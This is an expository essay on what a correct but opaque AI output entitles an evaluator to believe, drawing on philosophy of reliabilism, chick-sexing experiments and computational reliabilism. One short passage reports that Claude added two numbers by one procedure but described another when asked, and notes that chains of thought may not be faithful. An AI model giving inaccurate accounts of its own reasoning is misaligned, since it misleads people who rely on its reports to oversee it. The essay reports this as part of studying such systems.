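# Crediting reliable AI outputs when the method behind them is opaque

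## What is being credited, and to whom is the method opaque?

Artificial intelligence systems often give correct answers by methods that nobody, including their developers, can describe. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins with atomic accuracy even where biologists know of no similar structure. Durán considers such algorithms opaque, which makes it hard to connect their outputs with the rest of what scientists know.

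The evaluator is whoever relies on such an answer and has to decide what its correctness entitles them to believe. This may be a user, a tester, an auditor, a court, or a training process that rewards the system for its outputs. The system is the AI model together with any tools it uses. Its method is the process inside it that produced an output, not any account of that process that the system or its makers may offer.

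A hypothetical case helps separate the questions. A county archive gives scans of old photographs to an AI system, which returns a year for each. The years are right wherever the archivists can check them. When an archivist asks the system how it arrived at a date, it gives no useful answer.

### Written programs and trained networks

A programmer could try to date photographs with hand-written rules. If a photograph shows electric trams on a street, one rule might exclude the years before the tram line opened. Another might exclude years based on the type of headlamp on the cars. The programmer has a reason for each rule, and a colleague can find and correct the rule that produced a wrong date.

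The archive's system has no such lines. It is a neural network, which does simple arithmetic in many layers. The scan is represented as numbers giving the brightness of each point. The first layer multiplies these by other numbers, called parameters or weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function (one that turns negative sums into zero, say) and passes the results to the next layer, which repeats the process. The last layer's sums give the year. The developers write the code for this arithmetic, but they do not choose the parameters. They start with random values. Then they run the network on photographs whose dates they know, measure the error, and use a training procedure to adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat these steps many times. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained by the same kind of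 procedure to predict the next word in a text.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's language model, Claude, learns its own strategies in training. These strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word it writes, and they "arrive inscrutable to us", the developers. The developers can print out every parameter, but a value such as 0.0173 means nothing alone because its effect depends on the other parameters it combines with. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, cite the philosopher Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how a particular run went on particular hardware and data. A network's developers have the code and can record a run to the last digit, but they lack an account of how the algorithm works as a whole.

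Biologists face a similar gap. They have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, as Henry (2026) notes in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, but they still argue about what the wiring does.

### Opaque to whom, and when

The usual definition of opacity comes from *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if at least one of its "epistemically relevant elements" is then unknown to the agent. It is essentially opaque if the agent's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Which elements are relevant can vary with the agent. For example, one mathematician may treat a step in a proof as part of the theorem's justification, while another finds it too trivial to mention.

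Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, redefined opacity in terms of two ways an agent can fail to know the steps of a process. The agent may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the machine discards them too fast, or may have access but be unable to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time. Their example of a process that is not opaque is a program that prints "hello world", run by someone who knows the machine's circuits and can justify every step, which most people who run the program cannot do. Opacity depends on the time available as much as on the person. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines steps as opaque if the responsible decision-maker cannot follow them in time for the decision.

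So we need to say to whom a method is opaque. The archivist does not know how her system dates a photograph. She also does not know how her tax software calculates depreciation, but in that case the programmers do. Opacity to the user is common and often harmless, and a manual or a phone call may be enough to explain the method.

Researchers disagree about how opaque today's language models are to experts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its tracing tools captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand what they revealed about a prompt of tens of words. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offered a far more hopeful working hypothesis in October 2026. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model whose parameters anyone can download, suggested that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the essay's unit of count)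 have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023. The 90% and 1.7% figures come from different models and different measures, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress, but they show why the definition specifies a time.

Other researchers are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. The 90% and 0.01% figures probably differ partly because they count different things. Knowing what a single unit responds to is well short of knowing how a whole network of units works together to produce an answer. *Practical Judgment,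 Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) calls neural networks opaque in principle as well as in practice. This claim comes close to Humphreys's essential opacity, and the failure of current tools would not be enough to establish it.

A method can also be opaque to the system that uses it. This can mean only that the system is unable to output a correct account of its method, which leaves open whether an AI system knows anything. For example, Claude added 36 and 59 by one procedure but described another when asked. In that case, the researchers knew more about the method than Claude could report. People are in a somewhat similar position, since, as Anthropic remarks, even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work.

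### Secrecy and complexity

Some methods are opaque only because their owners keep them secret. American courts use COMPAS, a proprietary program that outsiders cannot examine, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Doboszewski and Elder, citing earlier work by Rudin, report that its documentation indicates the calculation is simple enough for people to follow. Disclosing the method would remove this kind of opacity. The parameters of Qwen3-32B are already public, but experts still disagree about how much of such a model they understand.

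Complexity is easier to confuse with opacity, partly because Humphreys linked the two closely. Durán, in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*, quotes a 2004 passage in which Humphreys imagined slowing a computation until a person could examine each step, and concluded that the process would then become transparent. This is plausible for a simulation whose equations scientists wrote themselves, since they know what each step is for, but not for the photograph system. An archivist could spend a lifetime checking its multiplications, find no error, and still have no idea why the answer was 1926. Conversely, adding up ten million invoices takes more steps than anyone could check by hand, but the method is easy to understand.

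Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, raises a related difficulty for Humphreys's definition, because the number of "elements" in a computation depends on how finely one divides it. A scientist who divides a simulation coarsely gets few elements and can know their results. Dividing it into single additions gives far too many to know, but then it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By this definition, the invoices are only slightly opaque and the network is considerably more so.

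The "why" can be ambiguous. Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes two kinds of opacity. As Doboszewski and Elder explain them, one concerns why a network gives a certain output for a certain input, and the other concerns why training gave its parameters their values. An evaluator judging a single answer mostly needs the first explanation. For that purpose, the relevant steps are those that matter to whether the output is right, and a method is opaque to a party that does not know all of them.

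### Access and tests

What a party can find out depends on its access. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and see outputs, but some interfaces include more in the output than others. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a text-only view, in which the observer receives only the response, from interfaces that also show the probabilities the model computed for the pieces of its text.

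White-box access also lets researchers inspect and alter a model's parameters and internal activity. Anthropic's researchers used it to study how a model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, replaced it with activity for California, and saw the answer change from Austin to Sacramento. This gave them evidence, which they could not have got from the answer "Austin" alone, that the model had used the state as an intermediate step and had not simply memorised the reply.

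The everyday phrase "black box" conflates lack of access with lack of understanding. Henry separates the two. A person who uses a model through a web interface cannot look inside it, while a person who has the weights can look inside but does not yet fully understand what is there. Looking inside can also mislead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite reports in which standard tools for explaining networks produced plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. Those networks were untrained, so there was no learned strategy for the tools to find. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose routine analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

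Many language models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An observer with black-box access may be able to read it because it is an output, but it is faithful only if it correctly describes what the system relied on.

Evaluators commonly test systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets them compare systems. A score measures performance on those tasks, and any wider conclusion needs further argument. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* quotes that report's warning that benchmark results alone are not a reliable guide to a system's real-world usefulness or risk.

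### Four things an evaluator might credit

"The system got it right" can lead an evaluator to four different conclusions, and different evidence would overturn each of them.

| Credit | What the evaluator accepts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer | This particular output is correct | Evidence that the output is false |
| For reliability | Further outputs of a stated kind will be correct at a stated rate | A fair sample of that kind in which the rate is clearly lower |
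| For ability | The successes come from a competence of the system | Evidence that luck, leaked answers or an accident of the test explains them |
| For method | The system reached its answers in a particular way | Evidence that it reached them in some other way |

Durán draws part of this distinction by separating output accuracy, the correctness of a final result, from procedural accuracy, which concerns how a process carries out its steps. Durán also takes reliability to be a propensity and not merely a track record. Crediting a system with reliability is therefore a claim about its future outputs, and the claim needs both the stated kind and the stated rate. If an archivist says only that the system is "reliable", a wrong date can't refute the claim.

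Suppose the system dates a street scene to 1926. The archivist then finds the same picture in a newspaper from June of that year, with a caption saying that the photographer took it the day before. This settles the date, and she doesn't need a view about how the system works. (Reliabilists, who think a reliable process is enough to justify a belief, disagree with their critics about whether she could have believed the date on the system's record alone.) A colleague now suggests that the system must have recognised the cars and the hats. The newspaper doesn't support this explanation, since the system could just as well have used the white border of the print, the tone of the paper or a shelf-mark in the corner. She can accept the date without accepting the explanation, and she would still have good reason to accept the date if someone later disproved the explanation.

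She can learn more with black-box access by altering the prints and checking whether the system's dates change. Suppose the archive numbered its prints in order of date, and the dates go badly wrong once she paints out the shelf-marks. Then the system was using a shortcut, a way of getting right answers that bypasses what the test was meant to measure, and she should stop crediting it with the ability to date photographs. She can still credit it with reliability, but only on marked prints from this archive. Suppose instead that painting out the shelf-marks has no effect, but cropping the borders makes the dates wrong. Borders went in and out of fashion, so they are real evidence of a print's age. She can then still credit the system with the ability to date photographs, but she has reason to doubt the colleague's story about hats.

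A system can use the method we credit it with and still give a wrong answer. For example, it might date photographs by the clothes in them and be ten years off because a man is wearing his father's coat.

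## Can someone know a thing without being able to say how?

Suppose the archivist had never found the newspaper. The system dates the street scene to 1926, the date is right, and she believes it only because the system has been right so often. Does she know when the photographer took the picture? Philosophers have argued for decades over human cases that raise the same difficulty. Internalists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer can find reasons for it by reflection. Externalists think a suitable connection between the belief and the facts can be enough, even if the believer is unaware of it. Reliabilism is the best-known externalist view.

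### Goldman's reliable processes

The most widely discussed version comes from Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman observed that bad ways of forming beliefs, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while good ones, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning, mostly lead to true beliefs. Goldman concluded that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that causes it. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because close looks lead to fewer mistakes.

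Goldman uses "process" to mean a general procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. It has to be general because only a kind of event, not a single event, can be right 80% of the time. Goldman left open how broadly to define the kind. Reasoning needs separate treatment, because even flawless reasoning can lead from false premises to false conclusions. Goldman therefore calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its output beliefs are true when its input beliefs are true. In this theory, a belief is justified if it comes either from a reliable process that takes no other beliefs as inputs or from a conditionally reliable process whose input beliefs are themselves justified.

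Goldman concedes in a note that repeated use of the second rule creates a problem. Suppose each step of an argument has a 95% chance of preserving truth, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty steps of a twenty-step argument preserve truth is 0.95^20, or about 36%, yet under the rules the conclusion is still justified. Goldman answers that the theory describes our ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without thinking about such cases.

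Neither rule requires the believer to be able to state a reason. Someone may learn a fact from excellent evidence and later forget the evidence. She may then be unable to give a reason for the belief, but Goldman thinks it is still justified. Goldman also mentions savants who cannot report the calculations they carry out.

Two further arguments support dropping the demand for reasons. Goldman points out that young children and animals seem to have justified beliefs, although they have no views about where their beliefs come from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* sets out the second argument, that if a belief needs a reason, and the reason is another belief, then that belief needs a reason too. The chain either goes on forever, circles back on itself or ends in something that needs no further reason. A reliabilist can end it with perception, provided that perception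 is in fact reliable.

Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the belief-forming process. His theory therefore needs to be extended to cover beliefs that people take from machines, and computational reliabilism is one attempt to do this.

### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour attacked this kind of view in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) by imagining four people who are reliable clairvoyants. Three of them have evidence that ought to make them hesitate. Samantha correctly believes that the President is in New York, despite strong evidence that he is somewhere else. Casper has evidence that he lacks the power, and Maud has evidence that nobody could have it. The fourth, Norman, has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly,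 that the President is in New York City.

Norman is a counterexample to Goldman's first rule, which makes a reliable process sufficient for justification. To show that Norman's belief is unjustified, BonJour needs the further premise that justified believers must be responsible in what they accept. He thinks it is irresponsible of Norman to accept the belief because, from Norman's own point of view, it is no better than a random hunch. Zalabardo's *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem* rejects this premise and argues that it rests on a highly questionable idea of what rationality and responsibility require.

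Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990) contains a similar case, which the blog post *Mr. True-Temp* (2006) reproduces. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that accurately measures the temperature and causes him to think of it. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer asks whether Mr. Truetemp knows that it is 104 degrees when he thinks it is and he is right.

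Lehrer answers no, and his argument is about knowledge more than justification. Mattey (2002) explains in *Externalism and the Truth Connection*, a set of lecture notes on the book, that Lehrer rejects the assumption that the right connection to the facts is enough to turn a true belief into knowledge. Lehrer distinguishes having correct information from knowing that it is correct. Knowing that it is correct requires some assessment of where the information comes from, which Truetemp has never made.

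Changing the definition of the connection does not avoid the problem. Some externalists ask whether a belief tracks the truth, meaning roughly that the person would believe it if it were true and not if it were false. Zalabardo's *Inferentialism and knowledge* (2017) measures this by a ratio:

P(S believes p | p is true) / P(S believes p | p is false)

If someone has a 90% chance of believing a thing when it is true and a 1% chance when it is false, the ratio of those chances is 90. Truetemp's ratio is very high because his device makes him think "104 degrees" when it is 104 degrees and almost never at other temperatures.

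Lehrer uses a separate example to argue that knowledge doesn't require a good causal history, which neither Norman nor Truetemp shows. Raco is a racist who believes, out of prejudice, that members of a certain race are susceptible to a disease. He later trains as a doctor and finds good medical evidence that they are. Lehrer thinks that Raco now knows this, even if prejudice is still the only thing that makes him believe it. Reliabilists can reply that the evidence now helps to sustain the belief, so the belief has better causes than before. Lehrer answers by changing the story so that the evidence has no causal influence at all. It is then hard to say whether Raco uses the evidence or only has it.

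### Defeaters and faculties that belong to the believer

Goldman had already dealt with a related difficulty in 1979. Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia and that his memories of that time are inventions. Jones ignores them. His memory is reliable, but his beliefs no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore added the condition that the believer must have no other reliable process available that would have led him to give up the belief. Jones did have one, since he could have properly considered what his parents told him. Philosophers call contrary evidence of this kind a defeater.

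The condition deals with Samantha, Casper and Maud, but BonJour designed Norman to have no defeaters. Goldman replied in *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) that Norman does have one. Norman ought to reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would probably have seen some sign of it by now, so he probably isn't. Truetemp is in a similar position. Goldman's condition covers only thinking about evidence a person already has, so it does not require Truetemp to check a thermometer, but he has noticed his own odd thoughts and could wonder about them.

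This reply awkwardly implies that a child with Norman's power who was too young to reason in this way would have a justified belief about the President, because she would have no defeater, while Norman's belief would be unjustified. *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016) argues that several other reliabilist replies fail and defends a version of the defeater reply based on proper function, the idea that a faculty can work as it should or fail to.

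Alvin Plantinga made proper function central to knowledge. His main argument, as Mattey describes it, is that a brain lesion might happen to cause true beliefs reliably, but their truth would still be partly an accident because the brain would not be working as it should. Truetemp is harder to exclude this way, because his device works exactly as the surgeon designed it to. The problem seems to be that the device isn't one of his own faculties.

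According to Graham's *Against Inferential Reliabilism* (2014), Jack Lyons traces the clairvoyance objection to a loose idea of which beliefs are basic, meaning that they need no support from other beliefs. On Lyons's view, perceptual beliefs can be basic because of the way a person's perceptual systems develop, and a clairvoyant power that appears overnight has not developed in that way.

Another response questions the example itself. *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* argues that Lehrer leaves out so much detail that readers make mistaken assumptions about Truetemp's situation. We might, for instance, picture him on the day after the operation. If he had lived with the device for ten years, his thoughts about the temperature would have matched thousands of weather forecasts and the feel of cold railings, and many readers would be more willing to say that he knows the temperature.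 But by then he would also have reasons to trust his thoughts, so the longer story no longer tests whether reliability is enough without reasons.

Mattey suggests that the two sides are describing different things. Ernest Sosa distinguishes animal knowledge, which requires only an appropriate link to the facts, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a view of how one is linked to them. Truetemp has only animal knowledge. Mattey considers it sterile to keep arguing about knowledge without saying which kind is meant. The distinction is useful, but we still have to decide which kind matters for a given purpose. Someone who knows about the implant can use Truetemp as a thermometer, but Truetemp himself has no good basis for betting his savings on his beliefs about the temperature.

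### Knowledge as success through ability

The idea that a faculty must belong to the believer leads to another account of knowledge. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa compares a belief to an archer's shot, which may be accurate, skilful, or accurate because it is skilful. If one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back, the shot is both skilful and accurate, but it hits the target through luck. Sosa thinks that a person has (animal) knowledge when the belief is true because of the person's competence. John Greco similarly holds that to say someone knows something is to credit them with getting it right. He requires the ability to be a stable part of how the person thinks, which gives him grounds for refusing credit to Truetemp.

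The theory explains a well-known kind of luck, named after Edmund Gettier. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Smith has very good evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and he reasoned competently, but his competence doesn't explain why the belief is true.

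Jennifer Lackey raised an objection in *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007). Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger knows the city well and directs him correctly. Most people would say Morris now knows where the tower is. But the stranger's knowledge of Chicago explains his true belief far better than anything Morris did. If the theory requires Morris's own ability to be the main explanation, he doesn't know the way. If a small contribution is enough, it is unclear why Smith doesn't know about the Ford and Barcelona, since Smith did more thinking than Morris.

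Greco replies with a football example. A player who receives a brilliant pass in front of an empty goal deserves credit for scoring, even though the passer did the harder part. Sosa similarly allows several people to share the competence behind a belief, so Morris deserves partial credit. This is a fair answer to the second half of Lackey's dilemma, because the stranger's ability and Morris's together explain why Morris is right, whereas nobody's ability explains why Smith is. But sharing credit also weakens the original theory considerably, because Morris's knowledge now depends mostly on an ability he doesn't have and can't describe.

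### Brandom and the person who relies on the answer

Robert Brandom's *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism* (1998) considers the problem from the perspective of someone who relies on another person's judgment. Brandom's main example is an expert on Central American pottery who, after years of work, can usually tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking at them, though she can't name any features she goes by. She distrusts these hunches and never reports a classification until she has confirmed it with a microscope and chemical tests. Her colleagues have noticed over the years that her hunches are usually right. When the tests confirm her hunch that a fragment is Toltec, her colleagues may reasonably say that she already knew it was Toltec before she took out the microscope.

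A second example starts from blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. They are only guessing, so they don't have beliefs that could count as knowledge. Brandom imagines a super-blindsighted person who has firm and correct convictions about the same things, but doesn't think of herself as a reliable judge of them. The third example is a hatchery worker who sorts newly hatched chicks by sex but can't explain how.

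Brandom accepts that people like these can have knowledge, and calls this the founding insight of reliabilism. But in these examples, the expert's colleagues also have an easily overlooked reason to accept her claim. They can argue that she calls this fragment Toltec and is usually right about such things, so it is probably Toltec. She can't use that argument herself, because she doesn't believe that she is reliable. In *Articulating Reasons*, a later book that Zalabardo quotes, Brandom says that calling something knowledge means attributing a claim to someone, treating them as entitled to it, and accepting it oneself. The colleagues' belief in her reliability gives them the reason they need to accept the claim, even though the expert may have no reason for it herself.

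The archivist is in a similar position to the colleagues. She can have a reason to believe "1926" even if the system has nothing that we would call a reason. Zalabardo lists three conditions that a reason must normally meet to turn a true belief into knowledge. First, the reason must be true. I may correctly believe that my neighbour is drinking water because I think she never drinks alcohol, but my reason is false if she drinks heavily and this is her first glass of water in years. Second, the reason must support the conclusion, which a compulsive liar's word does not, even when the liar tells the truth by mistake. Third, the believer must have the reason from a decent source, not from tea leaves. The archivist's reason fails these conditions, respectively, if the system is unreliable, if its record doesn't bear on this photograph, or if she has taken the record on trust from an advertisement.

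Brandom's second result is that some people can know some things without having reasons, but a whole community could not know everything that way. Imagine a community whose members have many true beliefs, formed reliably, but who never regard anyone, including themselves, as reliable and never give reasons. Nobody there could use another person's statement as a premise, because that requires treating the statement as reliable. Brandom doubts that such people would have beliefs at all. As Freedman (2008) explains in *Traumatic Blocking and Brandom's Oversight*, they would respond to their surroundings as a thermometer does, or a bull charging at a moving cloth.

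The argument depends on the premise that having a belief involves being able to use it in reasoning. A reliabilist who follows Goldman on animals and small children need not accept this. David Armstrong used a good thermometer as a model of simple knowledge, since the laws of nature connect its reading with the temperature. But the argument is more convincing as a claim about relying on other people. If nobody ever assesses reliability, nobody can tell the pottery expert from a colleague whose hunches are worthless.

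Brandom goes further and calls such cases exceptional in principle. Freedman accepts that not all knowledge could be like this, but denies that such cases are therefore rare. Similarly, most people in a town can eat bread they didn't bake, as long as someone bakes. Freedman's own example is survivors of sexual violence, who may hold firm, true beliefs about an attacker or about danger without having access to the memory that produced them. Many also live among people who deny how common such violence is, which makes it harder for them to trust their own judgment. Psychologists dispute the theories of blocked traumatic memory that the example relies on, but the effect of other people's denial doesn't depend on those theories, and it explains why someone might fail to see herself as reliable when she is.

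Zalabardo finds a gap in Brandom's argument. At most, it shows that beliefs for which a person can offer no reason must be exceptional. But a person may offer a bad reason, as with the tea leaves, and still have formed the belief reliably. Such beliefs are also counterexamples to the view that only reasons produce knowledge, and Brandom's argument does not show that they must be rare. The chick sexer, as Brandom describes him, has beliefs of this kind, because he would say that the chick looks male and be wrong about what he was going by.

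### How chick sexers tell

Brandom says he has heard that chick sexers believe they use sight but really use smell, and he names no study. Freedman repeats the claim as something that tests have shown, also without naming one. The best-known experiment on the subject supports a different account.

For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar first watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. A sexer opens the chick's vent and examines a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. Carlson circled the important area on a set of photographs. The researchers noticed that the bead was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it identified the sex.

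They then tested whether this was enough to teach the skill. Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience judged 18 photographs, half of them showing males, and received no feedback. Half the group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and which shapes to look for. Everyone judged the photographs again in a different order. Five professional sexers also took the test.

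| Group | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | not repeated |

The novices' errors changed as well. Before they read the sheet, they mostly had difficulty with different photographs than the professionals did (the correlation across photographs was 0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 between two halves of the professional group. The novices had started to make the professionals' mistakes, which is better evidence of a shared visual cue than the rise in their scores. Smell can't explain either result, because both groups were judging photographs.

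The study does not show that a minute's reading makes someone an expert. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types, and the professionals, who reported over 99% accuracy at work, never misjudged the most common ones. Weighting the results by how often each type occurs raises the professionals' accuracy to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%. With live chicks, sexers can also press on the bead to see its shape better, which takes trained hands. Smell could help too, though nothing in the study suggests it. The researchers also did not assign the novices to the two conditions at random, which weakens the comparison between them. Those who read the sheet were at Santa Cruz, and those who did not were at Buffalo.

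The skill was therefore much easier to explain than the philosophers' story implies. Some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while experts checked the results. They also spoke of matching each chick to one of many types, and Biederman and Shiffrar think they probably do this for rare chicks whose beads are misleading. So a rule that is accurate for most chicks may not fully describe what an expert does.

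Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, argues that skills of this kind are not unusual. Most people can recognise a chair or a tiger at once without being able to say which features they used. Readers feel that they recognise whole words at a glance, but when people in experiments were asked whether a word names a flower, they often accepted "rows", apparently because they had converted the letters into the sound of "rose". Experienced bird-watchers identify distant birds by an overall look that they call "jizz", but they usually want some further check. Horsey describes a wading bird that drew a crowd because nobody recognised its jizz, and that proved on a closer view to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

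Real chick sexers also differ from the super-blindsighted person in that they know how good they are. Hatcheries kept careful records, and sexers settled disagreements about a chick by cutting it open. In the 1960s one hatchery paid one cent for each chick sexed correctly and charged 35 cents for each error. At those rates a sexer had to be right more than 97.2% of the time to earn anything.

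## Is a machine's reliability enough to justify believing it?

The hatcheries that hired chick sexers didn't need to know how the sexers told males from females, because the records showed how often they were wrong. Durán and Formanek argued in 2018 that scientists can rely on computers on similar grounds. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts Goldman's reliabilism.

### From espresso machines to simulations

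Goldman compares a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine is little evidence about tomorrow's. Durán and Formanek apply the idea to computer simulations, which take far too many steps for anyone to check. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation yields trustworthy results most of the time.

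Durán and Formanek ask more than Goldman does, because scientists spend much of their time testing their methods. A researcher who relies on a testing procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it. Those reasons may depend on other methods that also need support, and Durán and Formanek concede that they cannot say where the chain ends. This brings back the regress that reliabilism was supposed to stop. Schmidt and Blatt point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026) that the theory is also a hybrid. The facts about the process decide whether a belief is justified, but a responsible person also needs reasons to think the process reliable.

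Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether different models give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu-like epidemic in Italy with two very different models, one of individual people and one of whole populations linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. The share of people affected was 5–10% larger in the population model, which the researchers attributed to its assumption that people mix evenly, so the agreement supports the timing better than the size. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of similar programs and the judgment of experts. Durán and Formanek rank expert judgment below verification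 and validation because it can be idiosyncratic.

Verification is harder to apply to a neural network because nobody has written down the rule it should follow. Grote, Genin and Sullivan add in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that deep learning lacks a theory that would provide formal guarantees. The case for a network's reliability therefore depends more on the other sources.

### Two definitions of a justified output

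Durán extended the theory to machine learning in a chapter published in 2026, which sets out two rival definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. Under the first, which he attributes to people who want algorithms to be transparent, a person's belief is justified if someone has shown the path by which the algorithm reached the output and the person has reasons to believe that the algorithm took that path. Under Durán's own definition, the belief is justified if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated the output. A system is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. Durán adds that, to achieve this, people must have designed, coded and maintained the system in accordance with a range of "reliability indicators".

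Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data and research papers. In 2020 a team led by Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The system's knowledge graph, a map of relations between diseases, genes and drugs, showed that baricitinib inhibits a protein that helps the virus enter cells. Advocates of transparency would cite this path through the graph as the reason to believe the result, while Durán would cite the methods and people that made the system reliable. The transparency definition seems too weak as it stands, since a person can follow every step of a calculation that starts from false data. Its advocates would presumably add that the steps and the data must be good.

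Durán divides the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, testing and error handling. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did badly on all of these. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and no backup mechanism prevented the overdoses the software caused. The second type is scientific practice, meaning the accepted theories and expert knowledge that people build into a system. BenevolentAI has this support because its graph uses established biology.

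Durán calls the third type the social construction of reliability, which covers debate, replication and criticism by other researchers. Durán relates that after Richardson's team proposed baricitinib, Favalli and colleagues warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes. Richardson's team largely accepted the warning for some patients, and later laboratory tests supported the proposal. This evidence is mainly about the drug, and would support baricitinib equally well if someone had chosen it at random. It therefore justifies crediting the answer, but gives less reason to trust BenevolentAI's next suggestion.

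Durán needs indicators because he considers reliability a propensity, which we have to infer. A system's reliability is how well it would do across an appropriate range of cases, including untried ones. He accepts that the range may be narrow. On his account, IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but only a fraction of its outputs in South Korea and Denmark matched the best diagnoses of local doctors. Doboszewski and Elder, who take a similar approach to the algorithms behind images of black holes, treat evaluating an opaque method's performance as a further question. Defining justification in terms of reliability does not establish which systems are reliable.

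### The classifier of criminal faces

Durán tests his theory on a case where a high score seems to deserve no credit. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defend a study in which they trained four programs to sort 1,856 ID photographs of Chinese men into criminals and non-criminals. A neural network performed best. Wu and Zhang concluded that their results "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces, and announced a "law of normality" by which non-criminals' faces resemble one another more than criminals' faces do.

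The network had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.954. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen photograph of a criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph of a non-criminal. Durán mistakenly reads the figure as meaning that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. That percentage also depends on the cutoff score for calling a man a criminal and on the proportion of photographs that show criminals. Wu and Zhang reported an accuracy of 89.51%, which *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) quotes.

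Even this lower figure sounds impressive until we ask how often the network would be right about men in general. Wu and Zhang did this calculation themselves in reply to alarmed journalists. They put the network's true positive rate at 89%, its false positive rate at 7% and the crime rate in China at 0.36%. The probability that a man is a criminal, given that the network says so, is then

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%

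Among 100,000 men, the network would correctly flag about 320 criminals and wrongly flag about 6,975 innocent men. It would still classify about 93% of the men correctly, because it would clear most of the innocent ones. A program that called every man innocent would do better, at 99.64%.

These numbers show a gap in Durán's definition. A system whose outputs are true "most of the time" can produce one kind of output, here "criminal", that is false 96% of the time. Once the definition specifies the kind of output, reliability alone is enough to reject the network's "criminal" labels.

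Durán's argument is instead that the two categories in Wu and Zhang's network have no connection with criminal psychology, social studies of crime or the laws that decide who counts as a criminal. He calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis". He concludes that Wu and Zhang are not justified in believing someone is a criminal from facial traits alone, however accurate their network is.

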